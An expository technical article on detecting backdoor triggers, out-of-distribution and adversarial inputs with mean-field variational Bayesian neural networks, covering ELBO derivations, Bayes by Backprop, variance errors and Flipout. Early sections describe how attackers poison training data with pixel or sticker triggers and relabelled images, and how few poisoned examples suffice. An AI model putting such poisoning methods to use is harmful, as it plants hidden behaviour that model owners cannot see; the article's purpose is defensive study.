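# Flagging suspicious predictions with mean-field variational Bayesian neural networks

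## What the detector has to catch, and why weight uncertainty might help

An image classifier is a neural network that takes a picture and returns a probability for each of a fixed list of classes. It does this for any picture, and the top probability can be high even when the picture is unlike anything in the training data or somebody has tampered with it. A detector computes a suspicion score for each input and flags the prediction when the score passes a threshold. Bayesian neural networks offer one way to get such a score. They keep a probability distribution over the weights instead of a single value for each weight, so one can draw several networks from the distribution and check whether their predictions agree.

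The owner of a handwritten-digit classifier may collect training images from outside contributors. A malicious contributor could add a small pattern of bright pixels to the bottom right corner of some images and change their labels to the next digit up, so that a 3 with the pattern is labelled 4. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) tested this attack on MNIST, a standard set of small greyscale digit images. The network trained on clean data misclassified 0.50% of clean test images. The network trained on doctored data misclassified 0.48% of them, but it gave the attacker's label to more than 99% of images with the pattern. Comparing the two networks' errors on clean images would therefore not have revealed the attack.

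High confidence doesn't rule out an attack either. Gu and colleagues also attacked a traffic-sign detector, using a yellow square as the pattern. When they stuck a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign, the network labelled the stop sign a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

### Three kinds of suspicious input

The pixel pattern is called a trigger, the doctored training images are poisoned examples, and a test image that carries the pattern is a triggered input. The whole attack is called a backdoor. The attacker has to alter the training data first and the input later. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes backdoor attacks as the only ones in the literature that need control of both training and test data (though an attacker who controls the source code can also plant one).

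An out-of-distribution (OOD) input comes from a different source than the training data, with no attacker involved. An example is a picture of a shoe given to a digit classifier. The classifier has no "not a digit" class, so it returns probabilities for the ten digits, as it does for any other input. *Logit Disagreement* (Raina, 2025) tests almost this case, with digits as the familiar data and fashion-product images as the unfamiliar data.

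With an adversarial example, the attacker acts only after training and tampers with neither the training data nor the network. The attacker searches for a slight change to an ordinary input that makes this particular network err. Gu and colleagues compare such inputs to bugs in a non-malicious model, whereas a backdoor is something the attacker has put there. Both attacks can use stickers on the stop sign, but without a backdoor the attacker has to compute patterns that happen to cause an error, while with one the attacker can choose almost any sticker in advance, including one that nobody would notice.

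### Predicting with many networks instead of one

Ordinary training searches for one setting of the weights that fits the data well, while the Bayesian approach also keeps the other settings that fit about as well. It starts from a prior, a probability distribution that describes which weight settings are plausible before seeing any data. The likelihood is the probability of the training labels under a given weight setting. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood, and rescaling so that the total is one, gives the posterior, which is the distribution over weights given the training data.

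To predict the label y of a new input x, one averages the predictions of all the weight settings w, each weighted by its posterior probability given the training data D. In practice one draws T settings and averages those:

$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, w)\,p(w \mid D)\,dw \;\approx\; \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} p(y \mid x, w_i), \qquad w_i \sim p(w \mid D)$$

*Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks* (Blundell, Cornebise and colleagues, 2015) describes the exact average as an ensemble of infinitely many networks. A finite sample of networks approximates this average. Subedar, Ahuja and colleagues (*Deep Probabilistic Models to Detect Data Poisoning Attacks*, 2019) drew 40 networks per prediction, and Raina drew 500.

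However, nobody can compute the posterior of a practical network exactly, because the network has too many weights and computes a function that does not allow exact integration. Mean-field variational inference (MFVI) replaces the posterior with the closest distribution in which every weight is independent of the others. Each weight usually has a Gaussian with its own mean and variance, and MFVI fits these by maximising an objective called the evidence lower bound (ELBO). MFVI is appealing mainly because it only doubles the number of parameters. A detector that uses it measures disagreement among samples from this approximation, rather than from the exact posterior.

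### Two reasons for an uncertain prediction

Averaging the predictions of sampled networks can hide disagreement between them. If two networks each give an image probability 0.5 of being a "4" and 0.5 of being a "9", their average prediction is 0.5 for each digit. The average is the same if one network gives 0.95 to "4" and 0.05 to "9" and the other gives the reverse, even though the two networks now strongly favor different digits.

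Aleatoric uncertainty remains even when the weights are known. The standard example is a badly written digit that could be a 4 or a 9, and Raina describes a set of 60,000 digits that researchers generated to be ambiguous in this way. More training images do not resolve the ambiguity. *JUCAL* (2026) points out that one can sometimes reduce aleatoric uncertainty by changing the problem and measuring something extra, so calling it "irreducible" is a slight exaggeration. For handwriting, a record of the pen's movement might reduce it.

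Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about which weights are right. For example, training on digits doesn't determine how a network should respond to a shoe, so two weight settings that fit the digits equally well may classify the shoe differently. Suitable training data could resolve this disagreement. If we knew an input's true class probabilities exactly, no epistemic uncertainty would remain, even if those probabilities were spread over several classes.

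A detector of suspicious inputs mostly needs to measure the epistemic part of the uncertainty. A scrawled digit may be worth checking, but it is not evidence of an attack or of a foreign source, and a detector that flags every scrawl will make the more interesting cases hard to find. The usual score for the epistemic part is the mutual information, which is high when sampled networks make conflicting predictions and zero when they all give the same class probabilities, even if those probabilities are evenly split.

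These definitions are less settled than their wide use suggests. In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024) found that researchers use "epistemic" for several distinct quantities, some based on density, some on information and some on variance. The choice of definition can change whether uncertainty counts as high or low. *Position* (2025) gives the example of a learner that has ruled out every value of a probability except 0 and 1. Its epistemic uncertainty is at the maximum if the term means disagreement between the remaining hypotheses, but far below the maximum if it means the number of them, because a learner that knew nothing would also consider every value in between. A detector that samples networks and compares them uses the disagreement definition.

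Epistemic uncertainty in this sense is not always uncertainty that more data would remove. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) constructs a case where all the uncertainty is epistemic by the mutual-information measure, and no amount of further data from the deployment distribution reduces it, but a single observation obtained by a different mechanism removes it completely. More data could therefore reduce epistemic uncertainty only if they are the right data, which matters in practice for anyone whose training images all come through one channel.

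### The detection hypothesis

The case for using weight uncertainty as an alarm is short enough to write as an argument:

1. The posterior is narrow where the training data constrained the network, so sampled networks give nearly the same predictions there.
2. Suspicious inputs lie where the training data did not constrain the network.
3. Therefore sampled networks disagree on suspicious inputs.

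The word "where" in premise 1 applies to the network's outputs. The posterior is a single distribution over weights, the same for every input, but the weights it allows differ in output more on some inputs than on others. Near the training data their outputs cannot differ much, because weights that get those examples wrong have a low likelihood and therefore little posterior probability. According to *An out-of-distribution discriminator based on Bayesian neural network epistemic uncertainty* (2022), the epistemic uncertainty for a new image should be lower the more images like it the training set contains.

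The grounds for premise 2 differ for each kind of input. For OOD inputs it is nearly true by definition, since an input from another source should not resemble the training data, although Raina calls high epistemic uncertainty on such inputs a hypothesis. For adversarial examples it is a conjecture about geometry. *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection* (2018) starts from the hypothesis that adversarial images lie off the manifold of natural images (the thin region of pixel space that real pictures occupy), where the model extrapolates without constraint. The premise is hardest to justify for triggered inputs, where Subedar and colleagues aimed for low uncertainty on clean images and high uncertainty on triggered ones.

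Even where the data leave the sampled networks free to disagree, the networks may still agree. The prior and the architecture also shape what a network computes far from the data, and they may push all the sampled networks towards the same answer. *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks* (2021) describes the favourable case, in which the prior allows a wide spread of outputs everywhere and the data narrow that spread only around the training points. Some Bayesian methods behave like this, but Henning, D'Angelo and Grewe (2021) report in *Are Bayesian neural networks intrinsically good at out-of-distribution detection?* that common neural network architectures need not, even with proper Bayesian inference. Low-compute approximations such as MFVI are therefore not the only source of the problem.

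### A poisoned training set puts the trigger inside the data

In the digit example, every training image with the bright pixels in the corner carries the attacker's label. These images count towards the likelihood like any other examples. Suppose one weight setting has learned the trigger and gives each poisoned example's label a probability of 0.99, while another does not respond to the trigger and gives it 0.01. If the two are otherwise equal, the first gains a factor of 99 in likelihood for every poisoned example. Ten poisoned examples make it about 10^20 times more probable. Real networks are messier, but Bayesian updating still favours weights that respond to the trigger. Networks drawn from the posterior may then agree on the attacker's label for the same reason that they agree on clean digits.

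The features that Gu and colleagues found in their non-Bayesian networks fit this account. The digit network had first-layer filters that appeared to be dedicated to recognising the trigger, and the traffic-sign network had groups of neurons in its last convolutional layer that became active only when the trigger was present. Triggered inputs are unfamiliar to the system's owner but resemble examples in the training set. Subedar and colleagues acknowledge that their own MFVI network learned the poisoned examples along with the clean ones, and conclude that it would have to train on clean data to tell them apart. A network trained only on clean data has no backdoor, so its role would change to monitoring another, compromised classifier.

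Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue more generally in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that a trigger is one more feature in the data, and that nothing distinguishes it from a natural feature without assumptions about the data or the attack. In one demonstration, they pasted hats onto pictures of cats in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, without changing the labels. The resulting classifier leaned towards "cat" whenever a hat appeared on something else. A cat in a hat is a plausible picture with a correct label, so it is hard to say why a detector should flag it. An attacker may not even need to change the training data, since adding a tennis ball to a photograph pushes an ordinary ImageNet classifier towards "tennis ball".

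Their argument implies that every backdoor defence relies on some assumption, stated or not. The assumption behind using weight uncertainty is that the poisoned examples have left the posterior noticeably wider on triggered inputs than on clean ones. This could hold if there are few poisoned examples, or if the network has learned the trigger only loosely. But an attacker wants the trigger to work reliably, which requires the network to learn it well.

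### What the defender controls

The method needs a distribution over weights to sample from, which not every defender has. In the outsourced setting of Gu and colleagues, the user sends a network design to a trainer and gets back finished weights, with a single value for each. The user controls neither the data nor the training run and can only check accuracy on a held-out set. Asking the trainer for means and variances instead would not help much, since a malicious trainer can set any returned parameter to any value.

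Controlling only part of the training may not protect a user from a backdoor. Gu and colleagues took a backdoored network for US traffic signs, kept its convolutional layers and retrained the rest on clean Swedish signs, as a user who had downloaded the network might do. The resulting network was 74.9% accurate on clean Swedish signs and 61.6% accurate on triggered ones. A network built the same way from an original without a backdoor was 70.2% accurate on the triggered signs, so the backdoor had partly survived in the convolutional layers.

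MFVI fits most naturally where, as in the digit example, the defender runs all of the training but the data come from outside. Inspecting the data by hand rarely works because so few examples may be poisoned. Khaddaj and colleagues say a typical attacker can poison around 1% of the training set, and they cite work in which about 100 poisoned examples were enough to attack a web-scale dataset.

The other resource is a small set of examples that the defender trusts to be clean. It is usually too small to train a good classifier, but the defender can score its examples to estimate how many false alarms a given threshold will cause. The defender does not know the trigger, so they cannot use the set to measure what share of triggered inputs the detector will catch.

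With the training run and a clean set in hand, the job has four steps:

1. Fit an approximate posterior over the weights to the training data.
2. Draw several networks from it for each new input and turn their predictions into a suspicion score.
3. Set a threshold on the score, using clean inputs that played no part in the fit.
4. Test the detector on fresh clean inputs and on triggered, OOD and adversarial inputs separately, since success on one kind says little about the others.

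## Fitting an independent Gaussian to every weight

Multiplying the prior by the likelihood gives the posterior only up to a constant. To fix the constant, Bayes' rule divides by p(D), the probability of the training labels averaged over every weight setting that the prior allows:

$$p(w \mid D) = \frac{p(D \mid w)\,p(w)}{p(D)}, \qquad p(D) = \int p(D \mid w)\,p(w)\,dw$$

Computing the numerator for one weight setting takes a single pass through the training data. The denominator, p(D), is an integral over all the weights at once. The smallest digit classifier that Blundell and colleagues trained has about 500,000 weights, so a grid with only two values per weight would need 2^500,000 passes, a number with about 150,000 digits. Farquhar (2022) points out in *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks* that averaging predictions over the posterior is another intractable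 integral, so knowing p(D) would not be enough to make predictions.

Variational inference replaces the integration with a search through a family of easy-to-sample distributions for the member q closest to the posterior.

### From a divergence to the evidence lower bound

"Closest" needs a measure of distance, and variational inference uses the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from q to the posterior:

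$$\mathrm{KL}\big(q \,\|\, p(w \mid D)\big) = \mathbb{E}_{q}\big[\log q(w) - \log p(w \mid D)\big]$$

Here E_q means the average over weight settings drawn from q. The divergence is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. It contains the posterior, which nobody can compute, but substituting Bayes' rule isolates the troublesome part:

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(q \,\|\, p(w \mid D)\big) = \mathbb{E}_{q}\big[\log q(w) - \log p(w) - \log p(D \mid w)\big] + \log p(D)$$

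The last term does not depend on w, so it comes out of the average. Rearranging gives

$$\log p(D) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{q}\big[\log p(D \mid w)\big] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q \,\|\, p(w)\big)}_{\text{ELBO}} + \mathrm{KL}\big(q \,\|\, p(w \mid D)\big)$$

The left side does not depend on q, so any change to q that raises the ELBO lowers the divergence from the posterior by the same amount. Maximising the ELBO therefore minimises the divergence without computing it. The divergence cannot be negative, so the ELBO cannot exceed log p(D). It is called the "evidence lower bound" because p(D) is also known as the evidence.

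The first term of the ELBO measures how well networks drawn from q fit the training labels on average. The second penalizes q for moving away from the prior. Without this penalty, the best q would put all its mass on a single best-fitting weight setting, and a detector would have no disagreement between sampled networks to measure.

Because log p(D) is unknown, we can't use the ELBO after training to determine how far q still is from the posterior. Within the same model, a higher ELBO means that q is closer to the posterior, but q may still be a poor approximation.

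### Two numbers per weight

In the mean-field family, q is a product of separate Gaussians:

$$q(w) = \prod_i \mathcal{N}\big(w_i;\ \mu_i,\ \sigma_i^2\big)$$

According to Farquhar, the name "mean-field" comes by analogy from physics, where the mean-field solution to a model of interacting spins ignores the correlations between neighbours. A Gaussian that kept the correlations would need a covariance for every pair of weights. For 500,000 weights, that is about 125 billion numbers, or 500 gigabytes at four bytes each, compared with one million numbers for the mean-field version. This difference in size is the main argument for dropping the correlations. Farquhar quotes David MacKay, who did much of the early work on Bayesian neural networks, as saying in 1992 that the diagonal approximation is "no good" because the posterior correlations are strong.

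A standard deviation has to be positive, and an ordinary gradient step could push it below zero. Blundell and colleagues therefore store an unrestricted number ρ for each weight and convert it with the softplus function:

$$\sigma_i = \log\big(1 + e^{\rho_i}\big)$$

A ρ of 0 gives a standard deviation σ of 0.69, and a ρ of −5 gives 0.0067. For large positive ρ, σ is nearly equal to ρ.

If the prior on each weight is also a Gaussian, with mean 0 and variance s², the penalty in the ELBO has an exact formula:

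$$\mathrm{KL}\big(q \,\|\, p(w)\big) = \sum_i \left[\log\frac{s}{\sigma_i} + \frac{\sigma_i^2 + \mu_i^2}{2s^2} - \frac{1}{2}\right]$$

Each weight contributes nothing while it has the prior's mean and standard deviation. Moving the mean away from zero costs an amount that grows with the square of the distance, while narrowing the distribution costs the logarithm of the narrowing. The data have to pay for both through a better fit. (The choice of s matters a good deal in practice.)

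### One training step

The other term, the average fit, has no such formula because the weights pass through several nonlinear layers before they affect the output. One can estimate it by drawing a network from q and measuring its fit. But training needs the derivative of this estimate with respect to μ and σ, and it isn't obvious how to differentiate a random draw. One can instead draw noise from a distribution with no adjustable parameters, multiply it by σ and add μ. The sampled weight is then a differentiable function of μ and σ.

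Bayes by Backprop, the algorithm of Blundell and colleagues, builds on this. Suppose that one pass through the training set consists of M minibatches (small batches of examples). With a Gaussian prior, a training step goes as follows:

1. Draw a noise value ε from a standard Gaussian for every weight.
2. Form the weights, w = μ + σε, with σ = log(1 + exp(ρ)).
3. Run the network with these weights on one minibatch and add up the negative log probabilities of the correct labels. This sum is the data loss.
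4. Add the KL penalty divided by M, so that the penalty counts once per pass and not once per minibatch.
5. Use ordinary backpropagation to get g, the derivative of the data loss with respect to each sampled weight, and convert it into derivatives of the total loss:

$$\frac{\partial\,\text{loss}}{\partial \mu} = g + \frac{\mu}{M s^2}, \qquad \frac{\partial\,\text{loss}}{\partial \rho} = \left[g\,\varepsilon + \frac{1}{M}\left(\frac{\sigma}{s^2} - \frac{1}{\sigma}\right)\right]\frac{1}{1 + e^{-\rho}}$$

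6. Subtract the learning rate times these derivatives from μ and ρ.

Step 4 is easy to get wrong because much software averages the data loss over a minibatch instead of summing it. In that case, the correct divisor for the penalty is the number of training examples, not M.

For example, a weight with μ = 0.5, ρ = −1 and a prior variance of 1 has a standard deviation of 0.313. If the noise value is 1.2, the sampled weight is 0.876. If the minibatch is the whole training set, so that M = 1, and backpropagation returns g = 2, the derivative for μ is 2.5. For ρ, the bracket is 2.4 + 0.313 − 3.192 = −0.479, and multiplying by 0.269 gives −0.129. With a learning rate of 0.01, μ falls to 0.475 and ρ rises to −0.999. In this step, the prior's widening effect on the distribution slightly outweighed the data's narrowing effect.

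The push comes from the product gε. If the loss curves upwards around the mean, then g tends to be positive when the noise was positive and negative when it was negative. The product is positive on average and shrinks σ. If the loss is flat in that weight, the product averages to zero and the penalty returns σ to the prior's value. The two forces balance when

$$\frac{1}{\sigma_i^2} = \frac{1}{s^2} + \mathbb{E}_q\left[\frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial w_i^2}\right]$$

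where L is the data loss over the whole training set. The second derivative in this formula is the curvature of the loss when weight i moves and all the others stay put. Training never asks how much weight i could move if another weight moved with it to compensate, and the two-weight example below shows what this omission costs.

Blundell and colleagues originally estimated the penalty from the same sampled weights instead of using the formula. This allows priors that have no formula, and they found that it performed about as well as the formula when both were possible. The method has changed little since. *Practical Bayesian Inference for Speech SNNs* (2026) still fits independent Gaussians by maximising a minibatch estimate of the ELBO, and *Bayesian Neural Networks versus deep ensembles for uncertainty quantification in machine learning* (2025) reports that practitioners typically add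 a technique to reduce gradient noise.

### From description lengths to backpropagation

The objective is much older than the algorithm, and it began as a way to stop networks from memorising their training data. *Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights* (Hinton and van Camp, 1993) describes a sender who transmits a trained network to a receiver, followed by corrections for its errors. Precise weights take many bits to send, so the sender can save bits by blurring a weight if the network works about as well without the precision.

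They measure the description length of a blurred weight as the KL divergence between its Gaussian and a Gaussian prior that the sender and receiver both know. The sender uses random bits to pick a precise value from the weight's distribution and transmits that value. Once the corrections have arrived, the receiver can rerun the same learning algorithm, recover the distribution and work out which random bits the sender used. Subtracting those bits, which have also been communicated, from the length of the transmitted value leaves the divergence. Adding the length of the corrections gives the negative ELBO.

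Hinton and van Camp could compute the expected error exactly only for networks with one hidden layer and linear outputs, and even then they needed a precomputed table for the hidden units. In *Practical Variational Inference for Neural Networks* (2011), Graves wrote that the approach had seen little use in eighteen years, and blamed the difficulty of the integrals in the exact calculation. He instead estimated the expected error by averaging over sampled weights, which works for almost any network trainable by gradient descent.

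Graves tested this on TIMIT, a standard set of recorded sentences, with a speech network of about 140,000 weights. Ordinary maximum-likelihood training gave a phoneme error rate of 27.1%, adding noise of a fixed size to the weights gave 25.4%, and learned Gaussians with a learned Gaussian prior gave 23.8%. The comparison is slightly uneven, since the network with learned Gaussians trained on all 3,696 sentences, while the other two held out 184 of them to decide when to stop training. The network with learned Gaussians also took 384 passes through the data, against 44 for maximum likelihood. None of these results measure the spread of the predictions. Graves suggested that predicting from the means alone works well in practice, but that would give only one prediction per input, so a detector would have no spread to measure.

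The exact derivative for his variance update involves second derivatives of the loss, which take a lot of computation, so he approximated them with squared first derivatives. The two match if the network models the data perfectly. Four years later, Blundell and colleagues removed the approximation by using the shift-and-scale construction of step 2, whose gradients are correct on average for any network.

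On MNIST, using networks with two hidden layers of 1,200 units, ordinary training misclassified 1.88% of test digits, and dropout, which switches off random units during training, misclassified 1.36%. Bayes by Backprop had the highest error, 2.04%, with a single Gaussian prior and the lowest, 1.32%, with a prior that mixes a wide and a narrow Gaussian. Both runs used the same family for q, so the difference comes from the prior.

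They also found that the learned standard deviations seem to help identify weights the network can do without. They ranked the weights by |μ|/σ and set the lowest-ranked ones to zero. Removing 95% of the weights raised the test error from 1.24% to only 1.29%, and removing 98% raised it to 1.39%.

The evidence most relevant to detecting suspicious predictions came from a curve-fitting task with one input variable. Predictions from the sampled networks were similar near the training points and spread apart where there were none, while an ordinary network gave a single confident extrapolation. The detection hypothesis requires this behaviour, but with only one input variable, one can see at a glance which inputs are unfamiliar.

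A later use of the method gives some practical support. In *BBQ-Networks*, Lipton, Li and colleagues (2016) trained a dialogue agent to book cinema tickets and let sampled networks choose its actions, so that it would experiment where the samples disagreed. On the full version of the task, it completed about half of its simulated dialogues, compared with 27% for a standard agent that experimented at random. The spread of the samples was evidently informative enough to guide exploration. However, exploration can work with a rough signal, and flagging suspicious predictions needs a more precise one because a detector has to rank one particular input above thousands of ordinary ones.

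### A model with two weights

The linear model w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is small enough to compare the mean-field fit with the exact posterior. The weights have independent priors with mean 0 and variance 1.9. All nine training examples have the input (1, −1), and their labels have Gaussian noise of variance 1.9. The labels therefore give information about the difference w₁ − w₂ but none about the sum w₁ + w₂. *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance* (Odgers, Riegler and colleagues, 2026) uses a mirrored version of this setup, with training inputs along the other diagonal.

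The posterior of such a model is exactly Gaussian. Its precision matrix, the inverse of the covariance matrix Σ, is the prior's precision plus a contribution from each example:

$$\Sigma^{-1} = \frac{1}{1.9}\begin{pmatrix}1 & 0\\ 0 & 1\end{pmatrix} + \frac{9}{1.9}\begin{pmatrix}1 & -1\\ -1 & 1\end{pmatrix} = \frac{1}{1.9}\begin{pmatrix}10 & -9\\ -9 & 10\end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Sigma = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 0.9\\ 0.9 & 1\end{pmatrix}$$

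The two weights each have variance 1, and their correlation is 0.9. They are correlated because the data constrain their difference more tightly than their sum, so both weights may be higher than expected, or both lower, as long as their difference stays about right.

Margossian and Saul (2023), in *The Shrinkage-Delinkage Trade-off*, prove that for a Gaussian posterior the best mean-field Gaussian fit has the exact means, and that the variance of each weight is one over the corresponding diagonal entry of the precision matrix. Here that is 1.9/10 = 0.19 for both weights. The balance formula from the training step gives the same answer, since the prior contributes 1/1.9 and the curvature of the data loss contributes 9/1.9. It is also the variance that w₁ would have under the exact posterior if w₂ were known.

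The variance of the prediction at an input x, leaving out the label noise, is

$$x^\top \Sigma\, x = x_1^2\,\mathrm{Var}(w_1) + x_2^2\,\mathrm{Var}(w_2) + 2x_1x_2\,\mathrm{Cov}(w_1, w_2)$$

At the training input (1, −1), the exact variance is 1 + 1 − 1.8 = 0.2. At (1, 1), which is not in the training data, it is 1 + 1 + 1.8 = 3.8. The mean-field fit has no covariance term, so its variance is 0.19 + 0.19 = 0.38 at both inputs.

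| Input | Exact predictive variance | Mean-field predictive variance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (1, −1), the training input | 0.2 | 0.38 |
| (1, 1), never seen | 3.8 | 0.38 |

With the exact posterior, the unfamiliar input gets 19 times the variance of the familiar one, so a detector could easily flag it. Because the mean-field fit drops the correlation between weights, it gives both inputs the same score, and no threshold can separate them.

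The mean-field variance is ten times too small at the unseen input and nearly twice too large at the training input, so the common description of MFVI as overconfident covers only one of its errors here. Odgers and colleagues prove that the two errors go together in Bayesian linear regression, because the ratios of mean-field to exact variance along the posterior's principal directions always average to one. In the example they are 0.1 and 1.9. When the prior treats all directions alike, as this one does, the mean-field predictive variance averaged over the training inputs is never below the exact one. A detector that uses the mean-field variance therefore scores ordinary inputs too high and strange inputs too low, which makes them harder to tell apart.

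Multiplying all the mean-field variances by a single factor does not fix this, because the two scores stay equal. The factor would have to be about 0.53 to give the right score at (1, −1) and 10 to give the right score at (1, 1). Odgers and colleagues found the same conflict on real regression datasets, using a model simple enough to compute the exact posterior. To match the exact predictions on familiar data, they had to shrink the mean-field variances. Matching them on unfamiliar data always took a larger factor, often above 1.

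The example depends on the training inputs lying along a diagonal. If all nine examples are at (1, 0) instead, the data inform only the first weight, so the exact posterior has no correlation between the weights and the mean-field fit equals it. The predictive variance is 0.19 at (1, 0) and 1.9 at the unseen input (0, 1), so the detector works.

Images contain some structure of this favourable kind. If a corner pixel is black (zero) in every training image, the data loss has no gradient for the first-layer weights connected to it, and the penalty keeps their distributions as wide as the prior. A bright pixel there at test time would pass all of that spread to the next layer. But if the training set includes poisoned images with that pixel lit, those weights do receive a gradient. Also, most of the ways an image can differ from others involve unusual combinations of individually familiar pixels,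 which is closer to the (1, 1) case.

### Why the fit comes out narrow

The exact posterior gives each weight a variance of 1, but the best approximation gives it 0.19 because KL(q‖p) averages log q − log p over draws from q. If q often produces weight settings that are nearly impossible under the posterior, log p is hugely negative there and the divergence is large. If q never produces some settings that are quite likely under the posterior, those settings barely enter the average. Minimizing the divergence therefore favors a q that is too narrow over one that extends into improbable regions.

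If q used the true variance of 1 for each weight, it would often draw networks in which w₁ is 1 too high and w₂ is 1 too low. This changes the prediction at the training input by 2, which contradicts the data, and the exact posterior density at such a setting is about 1/22,000 of its peak. An independent Gaussian cannot exclude these draws while keeping the harmless ones, in which both weights are 1 too high. It can make the bad draws rare only by shrinking in every direction. Reducing both variances from 1 to 0.19 lowers the divergence from 3.43 to 0.83.

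Margossian and Saul prove that for any Gaussian posterior, the fitted variance of a weight never exceeds its true variance, and that if any weights are correlated, at least one fitted variance is too small. Real networks have non-Gaussian posteriors. In the several non-Gaussian examples Margossian and Saul tested, the fit did not shrink every parameter's variance, but it did shrink the variances on average.

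The opposite divergence, KL(p‖q), averages over draws from the posterior and penalises q for giving low probability to regions where the posterior's is high. The independent Gaussian that minimises it gives each weight its true variance of 1. This divergence is hard to use for a network because it requires samples from the posterior, which nobody can compute, while the ELBO only needs samples from q.

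A wider fit would not have fixed the detector. With variances of 1, the predictive variance is 2 at both (1, 1) and (1, −1). An independent Gaussian always gives a predictive variance of x₁²Var(w₁) + x₂²Var(w₂), which doesn't depend on the signs of the inputs, so these two inputs get the same score whatever the weight variances are. The equal scores therefore come from the independence assumption, not from the direction of the divergence, which explains why the fit is narrow.

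A low divergence is also a poor guide to whether the variances are right. Margossian and Saul consider a Gaussian in which every pair of variables has the same correlation. As the number of variables grows, the divergence per variable shrinks to zero, but with a correlation of 0.9 every variance stays near a tenth of its true value. So even if we could compute how far the ELBO lies below log p(D), the gap per variable might be small when the variances are badly wrong.

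### The same problem with more weights

With more weights, the mean-field fit can fail in the other direction. The same geometry extends to a model with P weights whose training inputs lie along a single diagonal. In this example, the exact predictive variance is 0.1 for an input of length 1 along that diagonal and 1.9 for one at right angles to it. The two-weight case matches the earlier example, except that the inputs now have length 1, which halves the variances.

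| Number of weights | Mean-field variance, familiar input (exact: 0.1) | Mean-field variance, unfamiliar input (exact: 1.9) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 10 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| 100 | 1.61 | 1.61 |
| 1,024 | 1.87 | 1.87 |

With 1,024 weights, the mean-field fit's uncertainty is almost right for the unfamiliar input but 19 times too high for the familiar one. The data determine one combination of the weights but barely constrain any single weight, so each keeps nearly its prior variance. Odgers and colleagues prove that in the limit the fit returns to the prior's predictive variance everywhere, as if there had been no training data. The two columns are equal in every row, so the detector fails just as before, even though the uncertainty would look excellent to someone who checked only unfamiliar inputs.

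It is less clear how far this applies to neural networks. Odgers and colleagues trained two small networks on a sine curve with a recent mean-field method. The network with 512 units per layer had much wider intervals around the training data than the one with 16, as the linear theory predicts, but they call this evidence preliminary.

Farquhar argues that MacKay's objection is weaker for deeper networks. In a network with several layers, the output depends on products of weights from different layers, and these products can be correlated even when the weights are independent. A deep mean-field network could therefore represent uncertainty that the two-weight model cannot. However, Farquhar does not show that maximising the ELBO finds such a solution.

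## Getting the fit to work on a real network

The training loop above can fail on a large network. Krishnan, Subedar and Tickoo (2019), in *Specifying Weight Priors in Bayesian Deep Neural Networks with Empirical Bayes*, trained a video classifier with about 85 million weights to recognize 101 kinds of activity. Ordinary training reached 85.1% accuracy, but MFVI reached only 2.9%. Changing only the prior and the starting values raised MFVI's accuracy to 86.7%. These choices, and a few others that the ELBO doesn't specify, determine whether training produces a usable distribution to sample from.

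### Noise in the gradient

Step 1 of the training loop draws one noise value per weight, so every image in a minibatch passes through the same sampled network. If that network happens to be unusual, it pushes the gradients of all the images in a similar direction, and averaging over the images does not remove the error. Kingma, Salimans and Welling (2015), in *Variational Dropout and the Local Reparameterization Trick*, split the variance of a minibatch average into two parts:

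$$\mathrm{Var} = \frac{v}{B} + \frac{B-1}{B}\,c$$

Here B is the batch size, v is the variance of one image's contribution, and c is the covariance between the contributions of two images. Only the first term shrinks as the batch grows. If c is 1% of v, increasing the batch from 100 images to 10,000 only halves the variance.

Drawing a separate network for each image would make c zero, but a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs would then need a million random numbers per image. It would also lose the fast matrix product that processes all the images at once. The local reparameterisation trick avoids this by sampling the sums that the weights produce instead of the weights themselves. The input to unit j is a sum of independent Gaussian weights times known activations a, so it is Gaussian too:

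$$b_j \sim \mathcal{N}\Big(\sum_i a_i\,\mu_{ij},\ \sum_i a_i^2\,\sigma_{ij}^2\Big)$$

The layer now needs 1,000 random numbers per image. On an MNIST network, Kingma and colleagues measured 7.4 seconds per pass through the data, compared with 1,635 seconds when they drew a separate weight sample for each image. With batches of 1,000, the gradient variance was three to six times lower than with one weight sample shared across the batch.

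The trick is exact only if each weight is used only once per image. A convolutional layer applies the same weights at every position in the image, so the sums at different positions share their noise, and drawing those sums independently would sample from a different distribution.

Flipout, which Wen, Vicol and colleagues (2018), in *Flipout*, introduced, works for convolutional layers as well. It draws one matrix E of weight deviations (the σε of step 2) for the whole minibatch, and two vectors of random signs, s and r, for each image n:

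$$y_n = \bar{W}^\top x_n + \big(E^\top (x_n \circ s_n)\big) \circ r_n$$

The symbol ∘ means multiplying entry by entry, and W̄ holds the mean weights. Flipping the sign of zero-mean Gaussian noise leaves its distribution unchanged, so each image still passes through a correctly sampled network. Images in the same batch share the sizes of the deviations but not their signs, which removes most of the correlation between the images' gradients.

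Flipout needs two matrix products where a shared sample needs one, so each step takes about twice as much computation. Wen and colleagues found that the variance with shared noise stopped falling at batch sizes between 100 and 1,000, while Flipout's kept falling over the whole range they tested. At a batch size of 8,192, Flipout needed about a third as many steps, so training was 1.5 times as fast overall. With batches of 32, as in Raina's experiments on CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes), Flipout would probably not save enough steps to make up for the extra computation.

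### Choosing the prior

The simplest prior gives every weight a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation s. In a detector, s sets both how strongly the penalty discourages large weights and how much spread a weight keeps if the data do not constrain it. Raina used s = 0.1 for a small convolutional network on MNIST. With s = 1, a unit with 1,000 inputs of size 1 would have a standard deviation of about 32 under the prior, which would make most sampled networks useless.

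*Bayesian Neural Network Priors Revisited* (2021) found that the weights from ordinary training had heavier-tailed distributions than a Gaussian, though less so in deeper layers. Priors modelled on these patterns improved classification, but that doesn't show whether they would improve the detection of suspicious predictions.

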